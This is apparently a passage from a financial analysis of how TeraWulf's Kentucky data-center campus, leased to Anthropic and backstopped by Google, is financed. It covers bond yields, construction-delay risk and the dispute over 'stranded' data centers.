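The fourth hall brings in only a quarter of the building's rent, but Google's support for the other three quarters depends on it. Because each building has its own agreement, a late hall in one would not delay Google's support for the others. A single agreement for the campus would have been much worse for TeraWulf, because one late hall could have left all 401 MW without support.

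Google has reason to insist on the condition because, without it, Google might have to take over the lease on an unfinished building and depend on TeraWulf and Fluor to complete it.

Anthropic seems unlikely to default in those months, given how much cash it has just raised. A late hall would do more damage through missing rent and extra interest.

### Whether the support makes borrowing cheaper

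According to Moadel, Fleury argues that the Google agreements improve TeraWulf's "ability to pursue competitive long-term debt". Construction at Justified should last about 18 months from the planned bond sale, but the bonds will probably run for several years after that, so for most of their term, repayment will depend on whether the tenant pays.

If the new bonds ran for five years, like the Lake Mariner bonds, the final repayment would fall due in late 2031. By then the completed campus would have earned perhaps $3.5 billion in rent, but well over $1 billion of that would have gone to interest alone, so TeraWulf would have to borrow again to repay the $5 billion. The new lenders would look mainly at the quality of the lease, so a promise from Google or a good credit rating for Anthropic should greatly improve the terms.

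Investors liked Google's support at Lake Mariner. Bloomberg Government's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of bonds. But Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two steps below investment grade, and TeraWulf had to pay 7.75% interest. Google's own credit is far stronger, so the agencies evidently did not treat the bonds as Google's debt. One likely reason is that the buildings were unfinished.

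Fleury recently put the yield on those bonds at about 7%. That is below the 7.75% they pay on their face value, so buyers now pay more than face value for them.

A better-known tenant can lower the rate further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*, reported that bonds for a Texas data center leased to Amazon for 15 years yielded 6.25% in June. On $5 billion, paying 6.25% instead of 7% would save $37.5 million a year. The comparison is rough, because Cipher's deal was about a sixth of the size and came before investors became less enthusiastic about data centers in the third quarter. Fleury has described early feedback on the Kentucky bonds as positive but said it was too soon to discuss their price.

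The construction-period risk remains. If Fluor finished the whole campus three months late, TeraWulf would owe about $88 million in extra interest at 7% while it waited for rent, and Google would owe nothing. TeraWulf's equity would absorb the first losses. With $1 billion of equity in a $6 billion project, bondholders would start to lose money if the project were worth less than about five sixths of its cost, as a half-built data center easily could be.

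Lenders to Lake Mariner had slightly more protection during construction. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) described a plan for Google to pledge its TeraWulf warrants as collateral until the expansion was complete. The warrants were not strong security, because they would lose value if the project went badly, but nothing similar appears in accounts of the Kentucky deal.

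Fluor's guaranteed maximum price would probably help bondholders more than anything Google has signed, at least until 2028. If TeraWulf and Fluor have not agreed on the maximum when the bonds go on sale, buyers will have to judge the risk of a cost overrun without it and will probably want a higher interest rate.

### The dispute over "stranded" data centers

In October, critics feared that some data centers would end up "stranded" without tenants, power or grid connections, leaving their owners with half-built shells. The criticism came as TeraWulf's shares were falling by about a quarter in a month. Prager replied over the weekend of 24 October. According to Moadel, Prager argued that TeraWulf arranges power, a fixed-price construction contract, a long-term tenant with investment-grade backing, and financing before it builds. "We may move dirt early, but we don't build on spec," Prager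 wrote. Building on spec means building without a tenant.

Hawesville only partly meets that description. TeraWulf had its electricity agreement and a signed tenant before piling began. In July it also said, according to Techzine, that an investment-grade party backed the lease, but Google did not sign until 4 November. When crews were installing pilings in early November, the construction contract's maximum price was still not set and the main financing was not in place.

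TeraWulf was using its own equity for this early work, as Prager could fairly point out. That is a normal way to save time, and the sums are small next to the full budget. But pilings are a much bigger step than moving dirt, because they have little value unless someone puts up the buildings they are meant to carry.

With Anthropic signed up, the more plausible danger at Justified is that money runs out before construction is finished. Whoever took over the site would still have a power supply, and would have a tenant unless Anthropic had used a right to cancel. Lenders who took over would therefore have a strong reason to pay Fluor to finish the job.
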